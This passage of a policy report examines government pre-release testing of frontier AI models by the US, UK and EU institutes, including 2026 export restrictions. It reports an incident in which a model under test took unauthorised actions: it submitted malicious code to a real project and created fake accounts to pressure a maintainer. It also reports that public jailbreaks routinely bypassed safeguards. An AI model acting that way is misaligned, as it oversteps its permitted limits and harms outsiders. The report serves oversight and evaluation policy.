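| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | No clause | No clause | Possible information sharing with UK AISI; no clause on publication or other governments | No |
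| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access", timing unclear | No clause | Company plans joint publications; no clause on other governments | No |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Unclear | Can include weights, source code and employee-level access | Outside experts must keep information confidential; no provision for sharing models with other Network members | Yes, with fines |

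The UK rows cover only the published memoranda, and UK AISI has had much better access than those memoranda suggest. The US and the UK are the two members with a clear record of testing closed-weight models before release. They differ partly in documentation, since NIST has publicly described a framework for this testing and DSIT's memoranda contain no equivalent.

Suppose a company plans to release a closed-weight model in three weeks. CAISI can ask for access under an existing agreement, and UK AISI can ask through its working relationship with the company. If the company agrees, either institute could start testing within days, perhaps on a version without safeguards. If the company refuses, neither institute has a published right to insist. The AI Office could try to insist, but it would first have to establish grounds for an evaluation, consult the Board and set a deadline. The company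 might also dispute whether the Act applies yet, and the release date could easily pass before they settled this.

Once the model is on the EU market, the AI Office can demand the weights and the same access as the company's employees if it has grounds for an evaluation, while CAISI and UK AISI still depend on what the company chooses to give them. This access may come too late to prevent harm from the launch, but the Commission can still require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Withdrawal is more useful for a closed-weight model, because the company can stop serving the model but cannot recall published weights.

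## Why joint testing before release did not extend to the whole Network

On 19 November 2024, the US and UK institutes published the results of tests they had run on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The next day, the Network published its pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. The US and UK institutes worked on both models, Singapore's institute only on Llama, and the other seven members on neither.

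### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic gave US AISI and UK AISI access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a "limited period" before releasing it on 22 October. The institutes have not said how many days they had. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

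In what the institutes called a joint exercise, each ran its own tests and helped the other with methods and interpretation. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) more accurately called the testing "parallel". The institutes do not appear to have run the same test and compared scores, as the Llama teams did, so one institute's results could not serve as a check on the other's.

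US AISI and UK AISI explain in their technical report that staff began with trial runs on a practice set of tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for faults in their setup that might make the model seem weaker than it was. After fixing the prompts and test environments, they ran the full set of tests and wrote up the results. Anthropic received their initial findings before the release, and a public report followed four weeks after it. The institutes do not mention in their summary whether Anthropic changed anything in response or could comment on the text before publication.

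The hacking results were close to those of older models. In the US tests, the new Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges and the best older model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. The UK used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The new Claude solved 36% of the "apprentice" level challenges, against 29% for the best older model. The safeguard results were clearer. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the US institute's attempts, and UK AISI could routinely get past them too. UK AISI also tested the model's biological abilities but did not publish the results.

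OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. It covers the same areas except safeguards, possibly because the institutes had tested a version without all the protections planned for release. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with the hacking tests, and two other US departments and agencies helped with biology.

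The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Problems remained after the first full run, so they made more fixes and ran everything again. With up to ten attempts at each of the 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best older model. It solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models could.

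The UK's hacking result for o1 is harder to interpret because the institutes published two scores for it on apprentice-level challenges, 36% in their summary and 46% in the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The best older model is listed at 46% in both documents, so o1 was either ten percentage points behind it or level with it.

In both technical reports, the institutes say that their findings do not show whether a model is safe to release, and that an updated version might behave differently. They also expected that users with more time would find better ways of using the models and, with Claude, more thorough ways around the safeguards.

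### What made two-party testing possible

The US institute had access to the models through its August agreements with the two companies, and UK AISI through its own unpublished arrangements, so neither needed to rely on the other.

The UK and US institutes had also agreed on how to work together, under a memorandum their governments signed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to carry out at least one joint exercise on a "publicly accessible model". The pre-release tests of Claude and o1 therefore went further than the published plan. The memorandum made cooperation easier, but the developers provided the models.

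In the same memorandum, the two governments committed to developing similar partnerships with other countries. They also made information sharing subject to national laws and to contracts, which would presumably include any confidentiality terms agreed with a developer.

### The obstacles to adding eight more members

No member appears to have said publicly why joint testing before release involved only two institutes, or whether the Network ever asked a developer to include the others. There is good evidence that several obstacles existed, but it is an inference that they kept other members out.

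**Developer consent** is the best-documented reason. Developers grant early access to one government at a time, and the published agreements contain no clause extending it to the Network. Singapore's team tested Llama alongside the US and UK that same autumn and went on to lead much of the next two exercises. As far as the public record shows, it lacked only a developer's permission to join the tests of Claude or o1. Any private arrangements it may have had did not bring it into those tests.

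Confidentiality is also well documented, although the terms are mostly secret. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. A company might share these with two governments it knows well but hesitate to share them with ten. UK AISI has not disclosed even the developer of a recent model code-named DERWENT, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its work. An institute that keeps a developer's name from the public is probably not free to pass the model to nine partners, though it might be allowed to tell them more than it publishes.

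Security became a much more visible problem in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. Its staff had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

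AISI (2026) later concluded that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm" whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic accepted that its security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed to the incident, and paused some outside cyber evaluations. An incident at one of the most experienced institutes in the Network gives developers reason to worry about ten separate test sites. But it happened almost two years after the first joint test, so it cannot explain why that test had only two participants. Developers may have had similar worries in 2024, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

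**Short test windows** are also documented, but they matter less than they seem to because ten institutes working in parallel need no more days than two. The extra time goes into agreeing on methods beforehand and working out afterwards why scores differ, as the Llama teams had to do. A faulty early version adds to the delay. If ten teams had received the same version of o1 as the US and UK, each would have had to discover the same problems with tools or wait for one team to fix them and share its code.

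**Staffing was uneven** across the Network, though this is documented for some members and only a reasonable guess for others. Australia was still setting up its institute in 2026 and the EU's unit was small, while the US institute could call on specialists from across the federal government. But a small institute could contribute without repeating the whole test, by checking how well a model's safeguards work in local languages. Members had already done this with open-weight models.

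Consent and confidentiality were probably the main reasons other members did not take part. The other problems would make a test with ten institutes slow and awkward, but they do not explain why there was no test with three.

### When the developer's home government objects

A developer's consent may not be enough for a foreign institute to test a model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and in 2026 the US government began to influence which foreigners could use their models and when.

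The first restrictions affected customers as well as testers. In June, according to WHYY's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*, the Trump administration told Anthropic that it knew a way around the safeguards on newly released models, and then banned their export. The fear was that attackers could use such models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The government also asked OpenAI to delay releasing its GPT-5.6 models publicly. OpenAI complied but, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, objected to making such a process permanent, partly because it kept the tools from "global partners who need them".

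An executive order meanwhile set up a framework for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models. Newsday (2026) puts the maximum period at 30 days before public release. Such a review can prevent foreign testers from examining a model before release, even if nobody formally excludes them. For example, an institute that has to wait for a 30-day US review gets no time with the model if the company launches it on day 31.

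On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved US organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times found that comparable American organisations had received access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch, and Anthropic did not explain the decision.

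Anthropic's announcement suggests that the US government was involved in deciding who got access. The company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to offer Mythos 5.1 to more domestic and international partners. However, UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though the US government had restricted that model too. The July incident is another possible reason, since Anthropic had paused some outside testing after it, but that would not explain why American testers still had access.

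On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

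A senior US official told Politico that the administration made the request because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws could expose many at once, so it makes some sense to give defenders access first. This argument is much stronger against a worldwide release than against a test by a few named staff at an allied government's institute. The July incident strengthens the argument slightly, because it showed that a test can affect people outside the laboratory.

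The official also said that having the US review models first was "our policy with every new frontier model". Only a few weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This is consistent with the policy if US reviewers had already finished with Astra, but in that case the policy had left UK AISI enough time to test the model before launch.

The British government avoided a public dispute after the Mythos 5.1 report. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic, pointed to the Astra test, and said of the risks from AI that "no country can tackle them alone". The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared American companies were turning protectionist.

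On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and published some of the results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That version had its safeguards switched off, so Britain had regained deep access as well as early access.

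The export ban also affected the EU. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the ban ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing in September, it received Mythos 5 rather than the newer 5.1. There are no comparable public reports from the other members, but none of them is known to have had early access. The June ban cut off foreign users in general, however, so an institute testing one of these closed-weight models as an ordinary customer could have lost access overnight.

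These events also make it harder to imagine the Network negotiating access as a group. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the decision on Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW points out that a British-led network that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. That may overstate the risk, since the US is a member and reversed its request within three weeks, but no Network rule would stop the US from making another.

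### What could widen access

One option is pooled access, in which a developer would place an unreleased model in a single secure facility, perhaps run by the company or by one institute, and all ten members would send their tests there. This would address much of the security concern because the model would never leave the facility. No developer appears to have offered this.

The strongest objection to pooling is that it makes a single refusal more damaging. The developer could turn down all ten members at once, and its home government could close the facility to foreigners with one request. Members would also have to reveal their private test questions to whoever ran the facility. And the most useful tests may need more than a remote connection. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers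 find security problems such as jailbreaks.

**One member could test the model and share its results.** This option is closest to what governments discussed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and it requires only one developer agreement and one secure site. The UK's memorandum with Australia provides some of the basis for it.

But the other members would have to trust results they could not check. In the Llama pilot, the teams could explain their conflicting scores only by comparing logs from a model they all had. The most important results may also be the hardest to share. UK AISI kept its biology findings on Claude and o1 out of the public reports, and contracts or secrecy rules could keep similar findings from other members. The arrangement also depends heavily on the chosen tester. If Britain had been testing for everyone in September 2026, all the members relying on it would have lost their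 source of test results on Mythos 5.1.

Some critics, including Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, want governments to make independent testing mandatory. Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Such a law would have prevented a company from skipping the British test, at least for any model it wanted to sell in Britain.

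The difficulty is jurisdiction. Most Network members host none of the leading developers, so their main leverage is the threat to keep a model off their market. A company could accept being kept out and launch elsewhere first, especially if the market is small. It could also face one government ordering it to hand over a model and another forbidding it to export that model. A law in the developer's home country would avoid this conflict, but that country's government would still decide whether foreign institutes could take part.

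None of these arrangements guarantees a useful test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that key companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. In the o1 test, for example, both institutes had the model before release, but it was an early version that struggled with tools. They warned that a better-optimised version might score higher on many of their tests. Eight more institutes given the same version for the same few days would have had the same problem. To learn much more, they would have needed more time and a version closer to the one OpenAI released.
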